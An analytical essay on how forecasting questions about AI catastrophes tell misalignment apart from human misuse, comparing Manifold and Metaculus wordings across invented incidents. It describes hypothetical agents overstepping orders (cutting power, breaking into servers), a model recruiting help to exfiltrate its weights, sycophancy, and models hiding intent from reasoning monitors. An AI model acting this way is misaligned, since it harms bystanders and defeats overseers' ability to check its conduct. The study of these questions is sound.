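# Separating AI misalignment from human misuse when resolving forecasting questions about AI catastrophes

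## What the split between misalignment and misuse means

In a forecasting question, someone describes a future event and forecasters each give a probability that it will happen. Once the facts are in, someone answers the question and scores the forecasts. Some questions about AI catastrophes count only harm that an AI system does against the wishes of the people behind it, and exclude harm that people do using AI. The two kinds of harm are easy to distinguish in the abstract but may be hard to tell apart in a particular event.

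Suppose a freight company rents an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An employee tells it to knock a competitor's booking system offline for the weekend and to touch nothing else. The agent breaks in, but the booking system keeps restarting, so the agent cuts power to the whole hosting site. The region's ambulance dispatch system runs on the same site, and seventy people die before it comes back online. Reasonable people could agree on these facts and still classify the incident differently. Some would call it misuse because a human ordered the attack and used the agent to carry it out, while others would call it misalignment because the deaths came from a step the employee had ruled out.

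The resolver, which can be a person, a panel or a platform, makes this choice using the resolution criteria, the text that sets out which facts make a question resolve YES, NO or otherwise. This is often routine. One question from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, appears on the prediction market Manifold as *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* Its answer will come from a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study or from a similar study that an expert panel picks. The panel has some discretion, but it is looking for a number. A question that excludes misuse requires the resolver to judge what a person wanted and what, if anything, an AI system was pursuing, neither of which the resolver can observe.

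### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural causes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives usable definitions of misuse and misalignment, two of its four areas of severe harm from advanced AI. Misuse is harm that a user intentionally causes with the system against the developer's intent, such as when a hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment is harm that the AI system itself knowingly causes against the developer's intent, such as when it gives confident answers that pass human checking even though it has information that they are false.

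A mistake is harm caused by a short run of AI outputs when the system did not know they would cause it and the user did not intend it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, over a long enough period that there was, in principle, time to intervene. Correcting just one person's conduct, or one system's training or controls, would not have prevented these harms.

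This scheme depends mostly on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define broadly. On their account, a system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or in the process that trained it. The system "knows" the factor in the required sense if researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to detect it, even if the system cannot put it into words. An *extrinsic reason* is a factor in the surroundings that the system had no information about. In their example, an AI makes a mistake by telling a usually funny joke about death to someone who, unknown to the AI, is at a funeral.

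Intrinsic reasons come from wrong inputs to training, such as bad data or a badly chosen reward, or from flawed cognition that has some other cause. Shah and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate. A flattering assistant may show both, because human raters preferred answers that agreed with them and part of the model now predicts what the user would like to hear. In one experiment they cite, the model's assessment of an argument matched the user's stated opinion of it 80% of the time.

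This class includes far more than the rebellious machines most people picture. Shah and colleagues also count loan-scoring software that marks down minority applicants, even though it doesn't plan or conceal anything. A question writer who uses their definition must therefore count such cases too. A hospital triage system with a learned bias, if used in enough hospitals, could kill enough patients to resolve a question about "misaligned AI" as YES, and many of the forecasters would think that unfair.

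In the freight case, whether the deaths count as misalignment depends on what the agent had read. If it had opened a list of the site's customers that included the ambulance service, it could have predicted the danger, and the deaths look like misalignment. If it had never read such a list, cutting the power was a mistake. Shah and colleagues say that, for given inputs, examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, whereas the other three areas require looking at the wider setting. A developer with access to the model can examine it, but a resolver who has a newspaper report and perhaps a company's blog post can't.

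These definitions are also hard to use for resolving questions because one case can fit several of them. Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company, which is both misuse and misalignment. This overlap isn't a problem for their purpose, which is to group remedies, because a developer who faces a mixed case can apply both sets. But a forecasting question that offers only misuse or misalignment as an answer can't account for a case that is both.

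Read literally, the definitions overlap even in simple cases. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, and a hacker talks it into helping anyway. The hacker has misused the model, but the model has also caused harm against the developer's intent, and in the expansive sense it did so knowingly. The scheme separates the two areas by judging whether the user or the AI has the bad intent. That criterion is sensible, but intent is also what there is least evidence about.

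### Developer, operator and user

An AI system can act against the wishes of any of three parties: the developer who trained the model, the operator who deploys and configures it, and the user who gives it a task. One party may fill several of these roles, as when a company trains a model and its own staff use it. In the freight case, by contrast, an AI company built the agent, the freight company rented and configured it, and the employee gave the order.

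Leaving the operator aside for a moment, a system can act with or against the user, and with or against the developer.

| | In line with the developer's wishes | Against the developer's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| **In line with the user's wishes** | Ordinary use; also an attack that developer and user both want | Misuse as Shah and colleagues define it, including most jailbreaks |
| **Against the user's wishes** | Refusal of a harmful request; also a system that its developer built to work against its customers | Misalignment if the system knew, a mistake if it did not |

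The definition of misuse from Shah and colleagues leaves out two cases in which a human seeks the harm and the AI system is the means. In the upper-left cell, a government trains its own model and attacks a neighbour with it. In the lower-left cell, a developer secretly builds a system to rob or sabotage its customers, to whom it would look exactly like a misaligned AI. The definition doesn't count either case as misuse because nothing happened against the developer's intent. Someone who writes a question to exclude harm by humans surely wants both excluded. For that purpose, misuse has to mean harm that a human directed or sought, with the AI system as the means, whatever that human's role. The narrower definition suits a company planning its own defences, because such a company has little reason to list itself among the attackers.

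The operator matters again when a question asks whether an AI system will cause some number of deaths by "acting against its operators". In everyday speech, "operators" could mean any of the three parties, so the freight case can have three different answers before anyone has looked into what the agent was doing or why. If the word means the developer, and the developer forbids cyberattacks, then the agent was acting against its operators from the moment it broke in. So is every model that a criminal talks into helping, which means the question includes the misuse its writer meant to exclude. If it means the freight company, the answer depends on whether management knew what the employee was doing. If they didn't, even the part of the attack that he ordered went against the operator. If it means the employee, only the power cut counts.

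Some existing questions use wording of this kind. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* requires actions that were not reasonably predictable "by its operators". Bensinger (2021) used more specific wording in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, a survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. One of its two questions concerned the risk from "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Because that phrase specifies the deployers, it excludes a large class of cases in which a model faithfully carries out an attack for the people who deployed it, whatever its developer wanted. It would not settle the freight case, where the company deployed the agent and the employee instructed it.

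### Why anyone wants the split

The most obvious reason for the split is that misuse and misalignment call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues propose to keep dangerous abilities from malicious users by securing the model's weights, training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and restricting some abilities to vetted customers. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training, followed by controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider in case the training failed. Some tools, such as monitoring, appear on both lists, but vetting customers does little about a misaligned model, and making a model perfectly obedient doesn't protect against a customer who wants to use it to kill people.

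Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a misuse-only event in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He defines a major AI-enabled terror event as a terrorism incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Such an event involves misuse by definition, because terrorism requires a human perpetrator. He also expects it to come from a model that is easy to misuse, either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and which is hard to safeguard, or a poorly protected model that the developer serves from its own computers. A high probability of such an event is a reason to work on safeguards and release policy, but it has little bearing on whether training produces systems with aims of their own.

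The other reason is that forecasters can agree on the total risk while holding different beliefs about AI. One hypothetical forecaster thinks AI systems will stay obedient and people will put them to terrible uses, so she might give 60% to a catastrophe of any kind and 2% to one from misalignment. Another thinks training will go wrong, and gives 60% and 45%. On a question that pools all causes, they would appear to agree completely. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* makes a related case for asking experts about scenarios separately, because it had become unclear which scenarios they found plausible, and knowing this would help to decide which ones deserve further analysis.

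The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a pooled question of this sort in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In the wave that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, respondents estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, the institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If they assumed that such an event would happen, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031.

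The Institute's summary of the question sets no condition on intent, and respondents evidently had many kinds of cause in mind. They most often expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation by humans. These causes include both mistakes and misuse, and an unknown part of the cyberattacks and military cases might be misalignment. Nobody can tell from the 62% how much of it comes from an AI acting against the people who run it, and the share could be anywhere from nearly none to most.

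The ranking also shows that a two-way split between misalignment and misuse would miss mistakes. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, whereas the Institute's respondents put infrastructure errors among the most likely causes. These views are compatible because Shah and colleagues are considering harm on the scale of humanity, while the survey's threshold is 50 deaths. So the lower a question sets its threshold, the more of its YES cases will be mistakes, and the more important it is for the criteria to include a category for them.

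Pooling misalignment and misuse avoids some disputes. Both of the people who disagreed about the freight case would answer YES to the pooled question without discussion, because seventy people died and an AI agent cut the power. People can still disagree about how large a part AI must play before an event is "AI-driven", which is harder to settle for larger catastrophes. The same survey covered a global catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe of that size a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe from any source by 2100, again with rapid progress, the median was 15%. Some of those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that one without AI is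 hard to imagine. If they are right, AI will play some part in nearly every disaster, and a resolver will need more than its presence to decide whether an event was AI-driven.

Sorting risks by topic instead of by cause does not separate misalignment from misuse. The research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland had 272 experts rate 24 categories of AI risk. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI acquiring dangerous capabilities and a 21% chance of harm from cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons. According to the press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), dangerous capabilities could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or the centralisation of power. The first figure therefore can't be read as the risk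 from misalignment and the second as the risk from misuse. The researchers add that the categories overlap and that the probabilities should not be combined into one figure.

### Krueger's objection

Some researchers think the division between misalignment and misuse is a mistake. The best-known statement of this view is David Krueger's *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" means existential risk and "accident" covers roughly what others call misalignment. Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because they gain from it and others bear most of the danger. He argues that calling the resulting disaster an accident excuses the developers, though they should have known better and some of them did know. He also objects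 to calling it misuse, because that suggests someone intended the disaster. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He later added that his main complaint is against treating the two words as the only options.

Many of the replies dispute what "accident" implies. Commenters pointed out that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. The commenters seem to be right about the word, but a question writer can avoid the dispute by not using it.

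In a better reply, a commenter asked what to call the difference between an AI that kills everyone when the people who switched it on did not want that, and one that does so when they did. He wanted to keep the distinction because, in his experience, newcomers keep assuming the second case however often he insists on the first. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. Another commenter had asked whether "intend" means that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it, and this matters a good deal for resolution. If foreseeing a harm counts as intending it, then a company that releases a system after its own staff warned of disaster has committed misuse, and much of what people fear from misalignment would count as misuse too. Criteria that define misuse by what a human sought avoid this problem. They also leave out recklessness, which Krueger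 would regret, but a resolver can record that a company was reckless without making the resolution depend on it.

One commenter offered a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become dictator with the help of an AI but fails to align it, the result counts as an accident, because his goals hardly matter if he could not steer the system. The rule works when the human's plan fails completely. It helps less in the freight case, where the employee got the outage he asked for, but seventy people also died, which he had not asked for.

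A defender of the distinction gave the hardest example in the exchange. Two countries each tell an AI to win a war, both systems do as their generals wish, and between them they kill everyone. He said this was neither unintended behaviour by the AI nor misuse, and conceded that the two categories make a poor dichotomy for existential risk. Krueger thought it odd to say that the designers had intended such an outcome, and suggested that intentions are best thought of as incomplete specifications. The defender replied that these are edge cases, and that an AI seeking power and killing everyone is clearly unintended behaviour.

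Krueger's account of why catastrophes happen seems closer to the truth than a choice between accident and misuse. The simplicity of that choice is less of a problem for a forecasting question, which has to classify events but doesn't have to explain them fully. Commercial pressure and inadequate testing will probably contribute to almost any AI disaster, whether a terrorist or a model takes the last step. If these causes could disqualify an event, hardly anything could resolve YES, and if they were enough to qualify one, ordinary terrorism would count. The criteria therefore have to depend on the act that did the harm and who sought that harm, and they have to say explicitly how to treat mistakes and cases like the two-country war. The Manifold question on rogue AI instead excludes incidents in which the operators knew about the risks and ignored them. If Krueger is right about how companies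 behave, that clause excludes most of the catastrophes its forecasters are worried about.

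## How existing questions draw the line

Anyone with a Manifold account can write a market, and the writer normally decides how it resolves. Each market about an AI disaster therefore shows how one person worded the distinction between what an AI did and what people did with it. Most of the markets compared here have fewer than thirty traders, and several have fewer than ten, so their prices are weak evidence about the future. Their wording is more useful, because the same event can resolve one market YES and another NO.

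Three invented events show how the questions differ. In the payment attack, a dismissed engineer tells an AI agent to bring down his country's card-payment network. He gives it no plan and lacks the skill to do it himself, so the agent finds the weak point, writes the code and carries out the attack. In the price search, a retailer tells its agent to collect wholesale prices. When a supplier's website blocks the agent, it breaks into the supplier's servers and wrecks the system that schedules deliveries to hospitals. In the gas failure, an agent runs a gas company's pipelines. The company's engineers have reported that it misreads one kind of pressure sensor, but the managers leave it in charge, and on a cold night it misreads the sensor and bursts a main. In all three events, the agent runs on a general-purpose model, nobody disputes the facts, and the harm is large enough and happens early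 enough to meet the requirements of whichever question is being discussed.

### Wording about the AI's behaviour

One approach is to describe behaviour that only a misaligned system would show. Manifold's rogue-AI market, which asks when such a system will have caused a million deaths, requires the AI's actions to surprise its operators. It also excludes deaths that follow from human decisions in which the AI serves "merely as a tool or assistant", such as in war. The surprise requirement is awkward for a total this large. The market adds up deaths from different AI systems if they fall within 365 days, so the million could come from many separate incidents. But after the first few incidents of one kind, an operator could reasonably predict the next, and it would no longer count.

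Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which concerns damage of more than $100 million in 2026, uses "loss of control" to separate misalignment from misuse. Under the market's description, which an AI wrote, control is lost if a system acts in ways its developers did not intend, evades human oversight, or "behaves autonomously in harmful ways". The last criterion covers nearly everything an agent might do wrong, including the payment attack. Two exceptions exclude much of this, because the market resolves NO if the damage came from "misuse by humans" or if the system was operating as designed. But nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line, so "as designed" has to mean something like "as its developer hoped", and the resolver would have to find out what that was. Traders gave this market a 25% chance on 9 May 2026, and it closes on 31 December.

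The strictest wording came from a complaint about a lax question. Rob Toews, a Forbes columnist, predicted that 2025 would bring the first real AI safety incident, such as a model secretly copying itself to another server, probably without hurting anyone. Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* resolves according to Toews's own later judgment of his prediction. A trader called ProjectVictory, who had found many of the earlier rulings questionable, offered to bet the price down from 40% to 20% if the market had stricter criteria and did not depend on Toews's assessment.

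ProjectVictory then wrote Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, which lists thirteen kinds of incident. Two of them, serious incidents and cybersecurity incidents, require harm that "can be directly attributed to misaligned agent behavior". A serious incident means a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage. For both kinds, someone must have "unambiguously demonstrated" that the AI acted "maliciously and intentionally" in pursuit of goals beyond what the user or developers intended.

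Malice is a strict requirement, and perhaps the wrong one. The agent in the price search broke in to get prices, without malice toward the supplier. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the break-in is still misalignment if the agent could have predicted the harm. The phrase "user or developers" is also imprecise. If going beyond either party's intentions is enough, a model that faithfully carries out a criminal's orders against its developer's wishes meets that part of the test, which ProjectVictory surely didn't intend.

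Metaculus, a site where forecasters enter probabilities instead of betting, has two questions that depend on the AI having failed in some way. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, number 7814, sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The title alone would include the gas failure, since misreading a sensor is a malfunction. But the fine print requires an AI system to behave unexpectedly, and excludes disasters that a human ordered or that came from human negligence, such as poor monitoring. The gas failure therefore doesn't count, because the managers did not act. The community estimate was 75% with 135 forecasters and later 80% with 141. Anyone who answered from the title alone was forecasting a broader class of events.

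In question 1495 of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, forecasters assume that a global catastrophe shrinks the human population by at least a tenth within five years, and estimate the chance that it will be due to an AI "failure-mode". The fine print defines this more broadly than the title suggests, as a catastrophe that results principally from the deployment of AI systems. In the earlier example of two countries at war through obedient AI systems, the deaths result from deployment although no system has failed. The estimate was 25% among 468 forecasters in June 2026. Because it assumes a catastrophe, it is AI's share of the total risk, not the probability that AI will cause one.

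### Wording about what the humans wanted

Other questions look at what people intended instead. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* counts an incident if insiders at a company worth more than $10 billion deliberately activated an agent that then harmed the company, without meaning it to. The damage has to exceed $1 billion, bankrupt the company or halve its market value. The question excludes any agent that a human deployed to do damage, whether the human was a disgruntled employee or an outside hacker. The writer adds that "it doesn't matter how closely the agent was following instructions", provided that nobody intended the instructions to be harmful.

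This addition makes the question much easier to resolve, because the resolver doesn't have to decide whether the agent disobeyed, misunderstood or did exactly what someone carelessly asked for. But it also puts misalignment and mistakes in the same class, which suits a market about damage to companies better than one about whether AI systems turn against people. Traders put the probability at 21% on 19 April 2026.

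In Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, the AI must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. A disaster does not count if the AI was correctly following orders from a human who "we agree was authorized" to give them. The market is one of a set with thresholds from 100 deaths, at 78%, to a billion, at 7%. *scrooge mcduck's shortform* explains that the set is meant to measure AI risk better than markets on human extinction, where people who correctly bet on extinction would not be alive to collect.

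If a question depends on authority rather than intent, it resolves NO when a general who has the authority to order an attack uses an obedient AI to kill ten million people, but YES when a criminal does the same, because nobody authorised him. This is a problem for someone who wants to exclude misuse, since the criterion excludes only misuse by governments and still counts misuse by criminals.

A trader raised the harder case of a virology laboratory that uses AI to design a bioweapon, with the pathogen then starting a pandemic that kills more than ten million people. The market's author, scrooge mcduck, had not decided whether this would count. He would consider it less of an AI disaster if the laboratory's staff had simply blundered or the laboratory had a poor safety record, and more of one if the AI had contributed more to the pathogen's infectiousness and virulence. He admitted that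 it felt shameful for a market maker to leave ambiguities this large. On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, another trader thought that somebody using AI to create a pandemic was the most likely way to reach the threshold, and wondered whether it would "even count".

Oleg Eterevsky's Manifold market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* draws the line mainly by who does the planning. It covers a single event that causes $1 billion in damage, with each death counting as $10 million. For deepfakes and AI-generated libel, the market excludes cases where people use AI as a tool, "like Photoshop", but counts a campaign that humans start and an AI largely leads. If an event falls in between, Eterevsky will resolve that year N/A. He applied the same distinction when a trader asked about someone who instructs an AI to cause a disaster. The disaster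 counts if the person gives only the order and no details, but not if the AI serves as a research assistant without overall control.

Another example in his comments doesn't fit this rule. If terrorists use ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb that they could have made from a manual, he would resolve NO. If ChatGPT invents a new type of bomb that makes a much bigger explosion, he would resolve YES. The terrorists plan the attack in both cases and ChatGPT only helps with research, so both would resolve NO under the rule about planning. His answers depend instead on how much the AI added to what the humans could have done anyway. Both tests are reasonable, but if a model designed a pathogen for a terrorist group, the question would resolve NO under the first and YES under the second, and a forecaster can't tell which Eterevsky would apply. On 30 October 2025 his market stood at 25% for an incident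 by the end of 2026 and 54% by the end of 2028.

### Wording about cause and blame

A third approach comes from the machine-learning researcher Carlini (2024), who invited readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* to answer about thirty questions. One of them became Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, which concerns the worst harm that an AI system will cause within a three-day period. The AI must be the primary cause, which Carlini says one could think of as "who is legally (or morally) at fault". If a bridge designed by an AI collapses and no human reviewed the design, the deaths count. If an engineer who knew the system was fallible reviewed and approved the design, the engineer is at fault.

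The word in brackets matters because law generally places liability on people and companies, so a resolver who insisted on legal fault would find almost nothing to count. Carlini evidently means something looser, because he would include deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault. He also has no particular need to isolate misalignment, because he wants to know how much damage the most severe AI catastrophe will do. He mentions intentional destruction by AI as a worry that others have.

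Others, like Carlini, blame the human who approved an AI's work. The company-damage market excludes buggy code written by an agent if a human approved or deployed it, but counts the same code if the agent deployed it alone. When asked whether the CrowdStrike bug would count if ChatGPT had written it, Eterevsky was hesitant to blame the AI for code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted. The exception is ProjectVictory's 2025 market, which has a separate entry for cybersecurity incidents "caused by AI written code" and requires only official confirmation that an AI wrote the faulty code. The difference will grow as companies let agents deploy more of their own work, because the same bug will then be blamed on the AI instead of the human.

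Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* takes its definition of loss of life from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which includes deaths "due to the use or misuse of a technology system". Like the pooled 2026 survey question, the market deliberately does not separate misuse from misalignment. It requires an official report or a major news organisation to name a deployed AI system as a primary cause of at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035, without attributing them solely to human error. One trader bought YES because of an article about AI weapons in Ukraine. The market's creator also agreed to count cumulative deaths from self-driving cars, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. The price of 73% in February 2026 therefore carries very little information about misalignment.

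FutureSearch, a forecasting company, uses a similarly broad definition but keeps the word "misalignment". In its question *Will AI fall significantly out of alignment with human needs and goals*, the definition covers AI that optimises a proxy for what people want, concentration of power through AI, the erosion of democracy and deliberate misuse at scale. FutureSearch forecasts 59% by 2046 and explains that this breadth makes the figure higher than forecasts of extinction or loss of control. It also lists obstacles to a YES, including that people may describe a harm as "human misuse" or corporate negligence instead of an alignment failure. If deliberate misuse at scale counts as misalignment, calling a harm misuse should not prevent a YES. But the question still requires harm "directly attributable to misalignment", so whoever resolves it has to separate misalignment from misuse even though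 the definition combines them.

Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster* is a question about the main cause of a disaster from AGI, meaning AI at or beyond human level across a wide range of tasks. Its competing answers include misaligned goals (21%), use by bad actors (18%), loss of control (14%) and unintended consequences (4%). These answers can overlap, and the price search would fit three of the four. A consensus of authoritative sources is supposed to choose among them. Someone resolved the market before any such disaster had happened, and a moderator had to reopen it.

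A narrower question resolved cleanly. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) required only that people widely attribute the disaster to "an AI cyberattack" before 2025, and Metaculus resolved it No in January 2025. Wide attribution is fairly easy to check, but "AI cyberattack" could describe either an AI that attacks on its own or a gang that attacks with AI, so the wording would have been much harder to apply if a disaster had occurred.

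### The three events, question by question

The table gives the most natural reading of each text. For the 2025 incidents market it uses only the two entries on misaligned agents.

| Question | Phrase that sorts | Payment attack | Price search | Gas failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, rogue AI | "not reasonably predictable by its operators" | Probably NO | YES if the retailer could not have foreseen it | NO |
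| Manifold, 2025 incidents | "acted maliciously and intentionally" | NO | Probably NO | NO |
| Manifold, loss of control | "misuse by humans"; "operating as designed" | NO | YES | Probably YES |
| Manifold, company damage | "intentionally activated by company insiders" | NO | NO if only the supplier suffers | YES |
| Manifold, ten million deaths | "authorized to give those orders" | YES | YES | Probably YES |
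| Manifold, Eterevsky | Who plans and controls the disaster | YES | YES | YES |
| Manifold, Carlini | "legally (or morally) at fault" | NO | Probably YES | Probably NO |
| Manifold, MIT wording | "use or misuse" | YES | YES | YES unless the report blames human error alone |
| FutureSearch | "deliberate misuse at scale" counts | YES | YES | Open to dispute |
| Metaculus 7814 | "AI malfunction", without negligence | NO | YES | NO |
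| Metaculus 1495 | "failure-mode"; deployment as principal cause | Unclear | YES | Probably YES |

Four texts lean towards YES on the payment attack and six towards NO. The engineer wanted the harm, and the agent did all the work. Writers who ask whether a human sought the harm get NO, while Eterevsky, who asks who planned it, gets YES. NO is right under the definition of misuse used so far. Eterevsky has a reasonable motive for answering YES, since an attack that one unskilled man can order is a new danger that AI creates. That danger doesn't involve AI acting against people's wishes, but his market is about harm that AI causes, and he doesn't claim to limit it to such cases.

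There is much more agreement on the price search, where nine of the eleven texts lean towards YES. The two exceptions are narrowly worded. The 2025 incidents market requires malice, which the agent probably did not have. The company-damage market requires the damage to fall on the company whose insiders activated the agent, so damage to somebody else's servers doesn't count. If lawsuits then bankrupted the retailer, the market's writer would have to decide whether the agent had "directly caused" the bankruptcy. A question about catastrophes should not accidentally exclude damage to third parties, since they will be most of the victims.

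Whether the rogue-AI market resolves YES depends on what the retailer knew. If the developer had published a warning that its agents sometimes break into sites that block them, the operators could have predicted the attack and the market would resolve NO, even though the agent would have done exactly the same thing. Whether a catastrophe counts could therefore depend on whether the developer documented its models' faults or kept them secret.

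The gas failure shows how the questions treat negligence. The rogue-AI market, Carlini's question and Metaculus 7814 would all probably resolve NO, but for different reasons, so a small change in the facts could lead to different answers. Suppose only the agent's developer knew about the sensor fault and never told the gas company. The rogue-AI market could then resolve YES, because the operators are innocent. Carlini's question would still probably resolve NO, because the developer seems morally at fault. The answer for Metaculus 7814 would depend on whether "human negligence" covers the developer's silence. Eterevsky has the simplest rule. When a trader described humans who had failed to make the regular checks on an AI that their contract required, Eterevsky called it "a clear YES", because the incident would still come from the unintended actions of a sufficiently general AI.

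His rule is better for most questions about AI catastrophes, because somebody will often have ignored a warning. But counting negligence doesn't make the gas failure misalignment. The agent made a mistake: it misread a sensor and had no way of knowing better. A question about misalignment should exclude the failure for that reason, not because the managers were careless.

The questions also disagree about autonomous weapons. ProjectVictory doesn't count a weapon that kills its intended target, and Eterevsky counts only a strike that its operators did not intend. The MIT wording counts even a weapon that works as intended, if a report names it as a primary cause of the deaths. A trader who moved between these markets without rereading the criteria could predict the war correctly and still lose money.

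### The dispute over "unambiguously"

A trader called WilliamGunn objected to the strict wording of the 2025 incidents market. Quoting its standard as "directly and unambiguously", he predicted that nothing would ever resolve YES, and that this would "say more about the resolver than the question". ProjectVictory replied that the criteria for misaligned agents were deliberately strict, so that a YES would mean something new had happened. The phrase was meant to prevent resolution based on speculation or rumours.

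Gunn objected that evidence about such things is never direct and unambiguous, and said it might be more honest to begin the question with "Will I believe that...". Traders wanted to know whether evidence that would convince most people would be enough, or whether they needed a sworn statement from an investigator that the AI was responsible and that the event would not have happened without it. Gunn suggested using a public repository of AI incidents, and pointed out that one of them already listed the man who had used ChatGPT to plan the Cybertruck bombing at a Trump hotel.

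ProjectVictory agreed that the bombing could be called an AI safety incident, though it fitted none of the listed kinds, and added an entry for another deadly crime planned with a language model. That entry stood at 66% in May 2025. In the same reply, ProjectVictory relaxed the standard to official confirmation that AI was directly involved, for example that a car crashed itself while on autopilot and not because someone drove into it. Nobody would have to prove that the incident required AI, because that would need too much speculation.

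That answer works for most of the list. Investigators can often establish from records whether an autopilot was steering, which is a matter of actor attribution (who or what carried out the harmful actions). Malice and intention belong to the causal explanation (why the actor did so). An official could confirm that the retailer's agent broke into the supplier's servers without knowing whether it acted "maliciously". So Gunn's objection still holds for the two entries on misaligned agents. Traders nevertheless had them at 47% and 46% in May 2025, which suggests that they expected a more lenient ruling than the text allows, or that too few people had traded for the prices to be informative.

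Gunn's remedies also have problems. Wording a question as "Will I believe that..." makes clear to traders that they are forecasting one person's judgement, but ProjectVictory wanted an alternative to the Toews market because that market depended on one person's judgement. A repository that lists a bombing a man planned with ChatGPT includes misuse, so an entry in it can show that AI was involved but not whether the cause was misalignment or misuse. The loss-of-control market lists two such databases among its sources, so it will have this problem if a large incident occurs.

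The company-damage market has a lower standard of proof. Its writer asks for a "preponderance of the evidence", the usual test in civil lawsuits, which means a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. This standard would help ProjectVictory's resolver a little. The resolver would not need to be certain of the agent's malice, but would still have to judge whether malice was more likely than not, with little evidence. The company-damage market works better mainly because it depends on who switched the agent on and what they told it to do, which will often be in the company's own records.

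## Observable tests that can stand in for intent

Unlike the orders an agent received, intent leaves no record of its own, so a resolver has to infer it. The two obvious sources of evidence are unreliable. A person whose agent has killed people has a strong reason to deny giving the order. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text is poor evidence of intent and should not be read as a confession.

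### What a reasoning trace is worth

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, often omits whatever drove the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints about the answer slipped into the prompts. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model's traces mentioned it 39.7% of the time and the best model's 89.9%. The rate across models was 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with somebody else's answer. Chen and colleagues used the same six types of hint in 2025 and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

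People who have the trace may still disagree about what it shows. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave acknowledgment rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The result also depends on which text the resolver sees. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. After an incident, the public is more likely to see an agent's messages and reports than its reasoning, which usually stays with the developer or operator.

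Multiple-choice questions may make traces look like worse evidence than they would be after a catastrophe, because a model can often answer such questions without much reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but also that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task. An agent that spends ten hours breaking into a network presumably needs its reasoning. But training can ruin a trace as evidence. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of recent AI incidents, describes an experiment in which researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts", and the models hid their intent while continuing to misbehave. Outsiders rarely know whether a developer has trained its model in a similar way.

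A resolver who has only a published transcript cannot check whether a particular reasoning trace affected the model's output, because that requires access to the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes removing reasoning steps to see whether the model needs them, or inserting a wrong step to see whether the rest of the output follows it.

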